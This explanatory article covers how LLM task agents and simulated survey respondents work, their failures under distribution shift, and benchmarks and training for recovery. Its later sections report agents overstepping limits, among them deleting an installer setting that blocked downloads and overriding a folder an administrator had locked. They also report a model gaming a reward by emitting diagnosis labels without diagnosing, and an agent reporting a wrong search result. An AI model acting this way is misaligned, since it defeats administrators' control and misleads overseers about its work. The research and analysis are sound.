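# LLM agents in unfamiliar situations, and the bias and misuse of simulated people

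## What LLM agents and simulated people are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing and then adjust it to follow instructions. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reads its situation, chooses an action and reads the result. People build *task agents* to get something done, such as fixing software or booking a flight. They build *simulated agents* to answer or behave as a person would, so that a researcher, a company or a political campaign can question a program instead of people. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, between agents that assist their users and agents that interact with one another, though their second group also includes teams of agents working on a shared task.

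In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This fits task agents well but simulated people rather badly, since a simulated survey respondent may answer one question and stop. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the field by how the output is used. Under its definition, a simulation produces data that a researcher can treat as if it came from human subjects, whether or not the program has any agency.

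### How the loop works

The *backbone model* is the language model that produces an agent's words and choices. It keeps no record of its earlier responses, so at each step a second program, the harness, has to combine the instructions, the stored memory and the newest observations into one text, called the prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the response is complete. Because of this random choice, the same prompt can give different responses. The harness then carries out any action specified in the response, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.

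Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote this down in a notation that still serves. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its context is everything so far,

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and the model supplies the policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of each action given that history. Their own addition was the "thought", a passage of reasoning that changes nothing in the outside world and simply joins the context for later steps. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, this method beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores.

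*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of a task agent at work. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's software agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The first prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current directory and the user's request. The model produces a little reasoning and a request to run the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command and appends the request and the file's contents to the prompt. The model then receives the whole earlier prompt unchanged, with these additions at the end, and produces its next response. This cycle repeats until the model responds with only a message to the user and no tool request. In this example, the model finishes by reporting that it has added a diagram of the client and server.

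Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces a conversation that passes a certain length with a shorter list of items that represents it.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) needed a different sort of memory for Smallville, the game village in *Generative Agents* with 25 simulated inhabitants. One of them, John Lin, runs a pharmacy and has a son, Eddy, who studies music. In the first step of their example, the prompt contains a summary of John's character, the time (4:56 pm), a statement that John is home early, and an observation that Eddy is out for a short walk. It also includes background from memory that Eddy is composing a piece for a class and likes to walk while thinking about music. The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react,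 and the model outputs a suggestion that John might ask about the composition. In the second step, the harness puts that suggestion into a new prompt with the question of what John would say. The model writes a friendly question about the project, which becomes an observation in the prompt for the agent that plays Eddy.

The background in John's prompt came out of a long log of everything the agent had observed, planned or concluded. Since the log does not fit in a prompt, the harness scores each entry:

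$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}.$$

An entry's recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the entry was last retrieved. The harness prompts the model to rate importance from 1 to 10 (cleaning a room got 2, asking a crush on a date got 8). Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the present situation. Park and colleagues rescaled all three scores to lie between 0 and 1, gave each a weight of 1, and put the top-scoring entries into the prompt.

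A response depends only on the model's training and the text of the prompt, so an event that the harness leaves out of the prompt has no effect on the response. One villager, Tom, had a memory of hearing about a Valentine's Day party and another of agreeing to discuss the local election there. When Park and colleagues asked about the party, the harness retrieved only the second memory. The agent replied that it was unsure whether there was a party but sure what it would discuss there. Park and colleagues note that phrases like "the agent went to the café" are shorthand and do not imply human-like agency, and this applies to all simulated people.

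### Kinds of simulated agent

The simplest kind is a *demographic prompt*. The researcher tells the model something like "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" (an example from Anthis and colleagues) and then asks the question. Everything else about the man comes from the model's training. Two real people of the same age, sex and ethnicity get the same prompt.

A *digital twin* is a simulated agent built from data about one real individual. The data might be an interview transcript or a set of survey answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins of 1,052 American adults built from such data. Some commercial products use records of the person's behaviour. The harness puts this material into the prompt and instructs the model to imitate that person. Some writers call any simulated respondent a digital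 twin, but only one based on a real individual can be checked against that person's answers or invade that person's privacy.

A *synthetic sample*, or silicon sample, is a set of simulated agents questioned in place of human survey respondents. The name "silicon sample" comes from Argyle and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in a human study, generated one "silicon subject" from each backstory, and gave these subjects the same tasks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes what has since become the standard procedure, in which researchers prompt a model with many personas, treat each response as one draw from the people who fit that persona, and add up the answers. The agents can be demographic prompts or digital twins, because the term refers to how researchers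 use the answers, not how the agents were built. The agents in a sample usually share a single backbone model, so their answers are not independent, even if there are a thousand of them.

In a *society* of agents, such as Smallville, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. Researchers can therefore study interactions, such as rumours and invitations, that don't occur when respondents are surveyed separately. Park and colleagues gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's party. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the twelve invited guests turned up.

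In an interview with Karpas (2026) for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Yale researcher Claudio Novelli describes a range of simulated voters for campaign work. The weakest is a persona invented by a chatbot. The closest to a real voter is a digital twin, which also raises the most legal problems and needs the most computing power. Novelli prefers the option in between, a synthetic population that matches the distribution of certain traits in the electorate without copying any individual.

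### From hand-written rules to a working industry

Simulated people are much older than language models. For decades social scientists have built agent-based models, in which each agent follows rules that the researcher writes in advance. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), such rules make results easy to interpret, but they limit the agents to situations the researcher foresaw and oversimplify real behaviour. Game designers faced the same limits. Characters in *The Sims* followed hand-written rules, and more ambitious systems, including simulated pilots for air combat training, added memory and planning but still chose from procedures that somebody had written. Language models removed the need to write those procedures but lacked long-term structure, which Park and colleagues added in 2023 with the memory log, periodic summaries of it, and daily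 plans. Without a plan, one agent would have eaten lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1. To test whether the agents were believable, the researchers had a hundred people rank interview answers. They ranked the full system's answers above those from cut-down versions and above those that paid human writers had composed in character. Because the villagers were fictional, the study could not test whether the answers were accurate for any real person.

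That question became pressing once people started to use simulations for decisions. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, finds several hot startups and hundreds of research papers on silicon sampling, and remains baffled that anyone thinks it a good idea. Academic researchers use simulated subjects mainly to pilot studies, which Anthis and colleagues consider the safest use because a false lead at that stage does little harm. Market researchers test products on them and campaigns test messages, while policy teams want to know how the public might react to a measure before it is introduced. Much of the appeal is financial, since fewer people answer surveys than used to and a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Ambuj Tewari's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026).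 Some institutions avoid the practice, including the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, which does not model public opinion with AI (Deane 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

### When conditions differ from training

A model's *training distribution* is the range of material it learned from and how often each kind of material occurs there. It presumably includes many arguments about American presidents, but none about a parking dispute that began in a small town last week. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Shift is distinct from difficulty, because an easy problem may involve a shift if its wording is unfamiliar, while a hard problem of a familiar type involves none.

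A high score can reflect a close match between an agent's test and its preparation, in which case it predicts little about cases where the match is poor. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) gave an early example from task agents. It re-examined ReAct, the method of Yao and colleagues, and attributed its success to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task that followed. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could make it perform worse. Newer models may well have overcome that weakness.

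For simulated people, the unfamiliar part is often the question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared a simulation with real polls. It came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would back for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The researchers wrote for Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people, so they had a stake in the outcome. The pattern is still plausible, because pollsters have asked about presidential approval for decades and published the answers where models could learn from them. Anthis and colleagues raise a related worry that research has mostly tested simulations on the best-known surveys and the most-studied populations. Good results there don't show how well a simulation would do with a new measure or a little-studied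 group.

### Failures that show and failures that do not

When a task agent fails, people can often tell because the task is not done. The user in Bolin's example replies that the new diagram is missing the bike shed. One of the ALFWorld agents in *ReAct*, working without written thoughts, kept issuing commands about a pepper shaker that was not in the sink, which no observer would have mistaken for success. Some failures are harder to see. Yao and colleagues read 50 of their agent's correct answers to factual questions and found that 6% rested on invented facts or reasoning, which a check of the final answers alone would have missed.

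For simulated people, that exception is close to the normal case. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), written for political consultants, Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. Within minutes the model lists the arguments that worked and the groups that moved, though no voter has said any of it. If the model's training ended before the debate and the prompt contains no account of it, the reply can't even draw on what the candidates said, yet it may read just as well. Porter argues that most of the harm comes from wrong answers that read like right ones, because these go into the strategy memo, while people would throw out ridiculous ones. The only sure way to catch such an error is to ask real voters, which is the expense the campaign hoped to avoid.

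Synthetic polls can sometimes be checked against election results. In 14 Senate races in 2026, they missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight.) Recht's distinction between forecasting and measurement explains why such checks are rare. A forecast concerns a quantity that will one day be known, whereas the best available standard for a measurement of opinion is another survey. Chapekis, Smith and colleagues at Pew (2026) made that comparison in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* and found the synthetic version poor overall and especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Recht accepts that the two differ but asks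 how far anyone should trust the online panel of humans. That is a fair question, but it is more a reason to improve surveys of people than to do without them.

Discussions of these systems often conflate three questions: whether an agent still works when conditions change, whether it represents people correctly, and who uses it for what. Answering one says little about the others. A task agent may handle unfamiliar conditions well while being used for theft, and a synthetic sample may run without errors and still give all its Republicans the same opinions. Accuracy can even make misuse easier, because a digital twin that faithfully reproduces someone's reactions is as useful to a person looking for a message to manipulate them as it is to a social scientist. In 2023, Park and colleagues listed tailored persuasion among the risks of their simulated villagers. Stanford HAI called for monitoring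 and consent for agents modelled on real people, because such agents hold sensitive data and can mimic the individuals it came from.

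## Adapting when the environment changes unexpectedly

A task agent that passes a test can do the job under that test's conditions. Users also want the agent to be robust, which loosely means that it keeps working when conditions get worse or change. Researchers use "robust" for at least four properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

### Four meanings of robustness

*Repeatability* is getting the same result on repeated runs of the same task. Token choice is partly random, so an agent may book a flight correctly on Monday and fail with an identical request on Tuesday. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the usual measure, pass^k, the probability that all $k$ runs succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the two as a lower and an upper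 bound. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent run, then

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and researchers average these over tasks. With $p = 0.9$ and eight runs, pass@8 is practically 100% while pass^8 is 43%. When the measure was new, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

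*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 and calls the result "robustness". An agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time has a pass@1 and a pass^3 of 50%, so its ratio is 1. An agent with an even chance on every task has the same pass@1, but its pass^3 is 12.5%, so its ratio is 0.25. The ratio is a useful measure of consistency, but the agent's environment doesn't change between runs, so the ratio doesn't measure how well the agent would adapt to a change.

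An agent shows *tolerance of noise* when it succeeds despite imperfect inputs, such as a vague request or a tool result with half the data missing. It shows *transfer* when it succeeds with tools or subject matter that were not in its training. It shows *recovery* when it succeeds even though an assumption fails partway through an approach that would normally have worked.

During a task, it can be hard for an agent to tell noise from a failed assumption. Suppose a tool returns a timeout error. If the network failed briefly, the error is noise, and the agent should try again. If an administrator has removed the service, an assumption has failed, and trying again wastes time. The error message may be identical in both cases, so the agent has to find out which one applies.

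Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from robustness. Their consistency measure averages $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. To measure robustness, they rerun the tasks with tool faults, rearranged data formats or reworded instructions, and divide the new success rate by the old one, capping the result at 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score also includes consistency and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so this finding does not show how much of the shortfall comes from poor recovery.

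### How AGNI breaks an assumption

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of recovery alone for terminal agents, which do everything by typing commands into a computer's text interface. Its pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), takes a task an agent can already do, finds something the agent takes for granted, and makes it false.

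They write a task as $\mathcal{T} = (I, E, G)$, where $I$ is an instruction, $E$ is an environment (usually a container, which keeps the task's programs and files separate from the rest of the computer) and $G$ is a grader, a set of scripts that check the outcome. In one of their examples, the instruction is to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it on the server. Successful runs start the server with `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. The instruction never mentions `nohup`, so the assumption that it works normally is part of the strategy, not the task.

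An *environmental novelty* replaces $E$ with a new environment $E'$ in which one such assumption is false. The instruction and the grader stay the same, and the task remains solvable. Here AGNI added a script named `nohup` that the system finds before the real command and that refuses to launch the server. Starting the server without `nohup` still works. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, launched the server directly, confirmed that it responded, and passed all three tests. In another run, the same model kept using `nohup` in its launch commands and failed all three.

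Choosing such a change by hand would be slow because terminal tasks vary widely and agents solve them in many ways. AGNI automates the work, using GPT-5.5 in every role. The model first attempts each task eight times, and the pipeline drops any task the model never solves. The model then analyses the attempts and lists what they relied on under four headings: what the agent expects to see, which tools it can use, what the system permits, and how the system responds to commands. It proposes five changes for each relevant heading and builds the more promising ones, each with a reference solution adapted to the new conditions.

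A broken task would make every agent look bad, so most of the pipeline consists of checks. The adapted solution must pass the unchanged grader in the new environment, which shows that the task is still solvable. The original solution must fail there, or else the change was irrelevant. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts with no hint of the change, and at least one must succeed. Finally, GPT-5.5 reads these attempts and rejects the task if any of them passed without dealing with the change, or if it tried to trick the grader in any of them.

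These filters exclude any change that GPT-5.5 can't overcome in eight attempts, which caps the difficulty at roughly that model's level. They also exclude changes that leave the original solution working, so AGNI measures what happens when a change matters but not how often changes matter.

With $P$ for the share of attempts that succeed, the quantities of interest are

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}.$$

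$P_{\text{base}}$ is an agent's success in the original environment, and $P_{\text{novel}}$ is its success in the changed one. $P_{\text{disc}}$ is its success in the changed environment when the instruction states exactly what has changed but gives no advice on what to do about it. The *adaptation gap* $\Delta_{\text{adapt}}$ is the drop in success from the original environment to the changed one. The *disclosure gain* $\Delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the increase in success in the changed environment when the agent is told about the change in advance, and the *recovery fraction* $\rho_{\text{rec}}$ is that gain as a share of the gap.

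### What one broken assumption costs

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections: 140 from Endless Terminals (ET-eval), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Each model had five attempts per task and at most 32 turns per attempt. Each table cell gives the adaptation gap in percentage points, followed in brackets by the two success rates it compares, in percent, for the original and the changed environment.

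| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
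| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

On every set, every model did worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, solved 94.5% of ordinary ET-eval tasks and 61.9% of the changed ones, a gap of 32.6 points.

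The models' ranking also changes. GPT-5.4-mini scores slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ordinary ET-eval tasks, but more than 12 points lower than both on the changed tasks. GPT-OSS-120B beats Grok-4.20 by almost seven points on the ordinary tasks but trails it by six on the changed ones. Someone who chose between these models by their ordinary scores would pick the worse one for an unstable system.

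A weak model can have a small gap because it has few successes to lose. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3 has a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-mini (14.3 points versus 29.3), but it lost a larger share of its successes (two thirds versus under two fifths). Singh and colleagues advise reading the gap alongside both success rates, and report that the reversals on ET-eval remain when they divide the loss by ordinary performance.

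Models rarely avoided the changes in AGNI, even though the assumptions those changes target came from GPT-5.5 and other models might work differently. Depending on the model and the set, between 90.7% and 99.0% of attempts touched the altered component, and at most 2.7% of successful attempts did not touch it.

On ET-eval, the only set with this condition, telling agents exactly what was different recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Applied to the average gap of 30.7 points, that is about 22 points. Agents still lost the remaining nine or so points despite having this information.

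None of the seven models is from Anthropic or Google. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and the newest model, this version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the end of July. Later, stronger models may well have smaller gaps, and a test with no tasks harder than GPT-5.5 can solve would soon be too easy for them.

### Noisy tools, unfamiliar tools and a shifting puzzle

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 24 models tolerate noise. The researchers based the types of noise on logs of real interactions. User noise includes vague, contradictory and long-winded instructions, and tool noise includes failed calls, truncated data and wrong facts. A language model adds the noise by rewriting the user's messages or the tools' results. The researchers tuned its prompt to do as much damage as possible to one fixed reference agent (they name OpenAI's o3) while keeping the task solvable,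 and then used the same prompt for every model.

On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with user noise and to 0.61 with tool noise. Qwen3-Max had the best score without noise, 0.87, but dropped to 0.56 with tool noise, below both GPT-5.2 and o3. Tool noise lowered o3's score the least of any model on this benchmark, from 0.70 to 0.57, even though the noise was tuned against o3.

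Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, mainly studied transfer. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools that look up names, telephone numbers, coordinates and prices. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks itself and receives a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. There were 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks. By the end of training, the imitating version solved about 82% of ordinary test tasks and the reward-trained version about 91%.

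The researchers then moved the test to medical registration, with new tool names and questions but the same underlying logic. The imitating version dropped to 59.2%, while the reward-trained one held at 87.8%. When the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on one another, the scores fell to 39.7% and 43.6% respectively, even though the tool descriptions stated the new order. In case studies, both versions kept following the old order. Reward-based training seems to have taught the model to read the tool descriptions for some purposes but not others. The comparison used a single small model and a narrow set of tasks, so the results may not apply to large commercial systems.

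*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game that combines many disturbances. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only a five-by-five window that may contain errors. Hazards spread, the rules of movement change every 25 steps, the game moves the agent elsewhere every 50 steps, and after 100 steps the agent's actions become less reliable. Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of its games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48%, GPT-5 mini won 34% and Qwen3 won 2%. On the largest, Gemini 3 Pro won 38%, Gemini 3 Flash 32%, GPT-5 mini 30%, GPT-5.2 26% and Qwen3 none.

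Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking is unstable, since Gemini 3 Flash leads on the middle grid with 42% and Gemini 3 Pro leads on the other two. The evidence for this is thin because a 40% win rate over 50 games has a standard error of about seven points, so chance alone could reorder the top models. Some of their tests of single disturbances suggest that moderate noise improves play, but these tests use five games per setting, which is too few to conclude much. The main experiment also has no undisturbed version of the same games, so it doesn't separate the effect of the disturbances from the difficulty of the puzzle. It does show that capable models often fail when several things go wrong together, even though the prompt includes a warning that the world may change.

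Each study's designers chose how severe the disturbance would be, so comparing losses across these studies can't establish, for example, that a broken assumption causes about as large a loss as a noisy tool. Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable.

### Where recovery breaks down

AGNI's records of individual runs suggest that agents often notice a change and still fail to recover from it. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the ET-eval runs by how far the agent had got in dealing with the change. An agent has *recognised* a change when its output treats the evidence as unexpected. It has *diagnosed* the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and *revised* its strategy when a different method gets past the obstacle.

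GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose the change in 78.5% of runs and revise its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Most of the difference between the models arises between recognising the change and diagnosing it.

Grok-4.20 often retried a failed approach instead, or a trivial variation of it. It did this in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such repeat, its next step was another repeat 45% of the time (9% for GPT-5.5). Trying a new approach without a diagnosis seldom led to success either. Grok-4.20 succeeded in 20% of the runs in which it got past the obstacle without identifying the cause, compared with 64% of those in which it had identified the cause. Some of that difference probably reflects the tasks, since an obstacle with an obvious cause is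 easier both to diagnose and to overcome.

This also helps to explain why disclosure recovers so much. An agent given a sentence that states the exact change no longer has to detect or diagnose it, and diagnosis is the step where weaker models fall behind.

Even strong models can go wrong when a change produces no error message. In one task, the agent had to count how many lines in some log files contained each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI had stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noted that the zeros were suspicious, repeated the search, and reported that the words did not occur. In one of its runs, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and gave the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8.

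Lv and colleagues found a cruder version of the problem in their small model. When the tool for adult ticket prices returned a notice that it was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement, the reward-trained version still solved 88.5% of the test tasks, while the imitating version solved 48.9%. The imitating version tended to treat such a notice as a normal result, make up a value and continue with its plan. Every tool call had worked in the examples it learned from, so nothing in its training taught it to change its plan because of what a tool returned.

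More reasoning before each action helps some models with diagnosis, but not all. Raising GPT-5.4-mini from low to high reasoning effort increased its success on changed ET-eval tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about four points lower at high. Reasoning effort may also explain part of the contrast between GPT-5.5, which ran at high effort, and Grok-4.20, which ran without reasoning. It can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest gap of any model on ET-eval. The contrast should also be treated with caution because GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, including its own.

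### What training changes

If agents adapt badly because their training environments are always predictable, the natural remedy is to train them in less predictable ones. Singh and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 8,000 training tasks in each condition. Their main method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. They also tried ECHO, which adds training in predicting the terminal's output. The last column below is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the rate on ordinary tasks, calculated from their ET-eval figures.

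| Training of Qwen3-8B | Ordinary tasks | Changed tasks | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half of the tasks altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
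| The same, naming each action's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training widened the gap, from 29.2 points to 45.8 with GRPO and 42.4 with ECHO, but it didn't make the model more brittle. With GRPO, the model still kept about a fifth of its success after a change (last column), so the gap grew because the model got better at the tasks without getting better at recovering. ECHO improved both task performance and recovery.

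Training in altered environments more than doubled success on changed tasks compared with ordinary GRPO, with little or no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. In the last row, the model also has to state with each command whether its purpose is to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding this instruction to the trained model's prompt raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with it from the start raised success to 37.9%.

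Rewarding the stated purposes directly worked less well. In one variant, the model earned a small bonus for trying new fixes after it labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. It then promptly used such a label after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But 41.2% of its commands failed, up from 17.0%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the label, which is easier than finding the cause of a failure. Two other reward schemes raised success by less than one point.

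Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, applied the same idea to noisy users and tools. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with noise in at most half of the attempts at each task, and made the noise harsher only once the model did nearly as well with it as without. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's score from 35.3% to 46.5% without noise and from 24.1% to 31.8% with it. The gap between the two widened from 11.2 points to 14.7, much as in AGNI. Training with noise produced higher scores on both versions, 47.6% and 36.4%, and a gap of 11.2 points.

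Training with too much noise can be worse than training with none. On a set of food-delivery tasks with noise, the success rate was 21.5% with the full method, 16.0% after training without noise, and 13.3% after training with noise in every attempt. Noise in every attempt also cut success on tasks without noise from 21.3% to 14.8%, presumably because a model that rarely succeeds during training has little to learn from.

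Lv and colleagues found that training an agent on one kind of disturbance mainly protected it against similar ones. When they altered 30% of their worked examples using several kinds of disturbance, the agent improved on two tests. In the first, a tool keeps its familiar name but its new description forbids its old use, and training reduced the performance drop from 50.4 points to 4.1. In the second, a tool redirects the agent elsewhere, and the drop shrank from 45.3 points to 5.3. Training only on surprising tool results reduced the redirection drop to 3.2 points but left the drop from the misleading name at 30.1. Training only on reworded tool names and descriptions left the redirection drop at 34.2.

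This limits what we can conclude from the other results. Chen and colleagues trained and tested with largely the same categories of noise. Singh and colleagues used a single pipeline to produce both the training and the test changes, though from different tasks. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, training in altered environments raised the 8B model's success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The trained model also remains far behind GPT-5.5, which reached 74.5% on ET-eval without this training. For now, choosing a stronger model improves recovery more than retraining a small one.

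### Artificial changes and real deployment

All of these disturbances are artificial, and a sceptic may doubt that they reveal much about agents in actual use. For example, the `nohup` command doesn't normally refuse to start servers for no reason. Agents might handle contrived sabotage badly but cope well with the ordinary problems of real computers.

Many of AGNI's changes are less contrived than that one. A repeated header line in a CSV file is a common nuisance. In another task, an out-of-date biography stays in place because of a real feature of Git, the standard program for tracking versions of files, that reuses an earlier decision about conflicting edits. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate every change for plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5, and 72% scored 4 or 5, where 4 means a recognisable change in real systems. But GPT-5.5 had also invented the changes, so ratings from working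 system administrators would be better evidence.

Even a perfectly realistic change leaves open how often agents meet one. If a fraction $q$ of real tasks contains a change of this kind, overall success is

$$P_{\text{base}} - q\,\Delta_{\text{adapt}}.$$

If the environment changes in one task out of twenty, the average ET-eval gap of 30.7 points leads to a loss of about 1.5 points, which many users would never notice. If it changes in every second task, the loss is about 15 points. AGNI estimates $\Delta_{\text{adapt}}$ but not $q$, the share of tasks in which the environment changes. This share surely varies a lot, from a test machine that stays the same to a company that updates its software every day. It also grows with the length of the job, since an agent that works for hours is more likely to encounter an unexpected change.

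In other respects the test is probably too easy. It makes one change at a time, in tasks of at most 32 turns, and guarantees that a solution exists. Singh and colleagues say their results do not establish that agents adapt reliably to several changes at once, or in very long tasks or open-ended use. The grader also checks only the outcome. In one task, repairing Python's package installer, the successful agent deleted a configuration setting that blocked downloads. This counts as a success even if an administrator had wanted the setting there.

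The sceptic is right that the absolute numbers don't show how often agents would fail in deployment. The comparisons between models are more reliable. Two models with nearly equal ordinary scores can differ by 12 points after a change, and it is hard to see why the tests' artificiality would cause that difference. An organisation that wants a figure for its own case can borrow from chaos engineering, which Singh and colleagues cite as a model. In chaos engineering, software teams deliberately break parts of their systems to see whether the rest keeps running. To test an agent this way, the organisation would copy the environment the agent will work in, change the things its successful runs depend on, and count how many tasks it still completes.

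## When an agent should stop instead of finding another way

As the deleted installer setting showed, AGNI's graders check only whether the agent finished its task, not whether it behaved acceptably when it met an obstacle.

An agent *oversteps* when it gets past an obstacle in a way that the people responsible for the system would not have allowed. When the agent can't finish within its permissions, they would usually prefer *safe failure*, which means the agent stops, leaves no damage behind and accurately reports what blocked it. Stopping is not enough if the agent leaves a database update half done or reports it as complete.

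### The read-only folder

Suppose an agent has to save a report in a certain folder but gets an error because the folder has become read-only. The agent's account has permission to change that setting. In this example from Singh and colleagues, an agent that restores write access and saves the report has adapted successfully, because they count any route to the original goal as success. Few people would object if a faulty update had locked the folder. But if an administrator had locked it so that auditors could copy the contents, the same command would override the administrator's decision. The agent may see the same error message in both cases.

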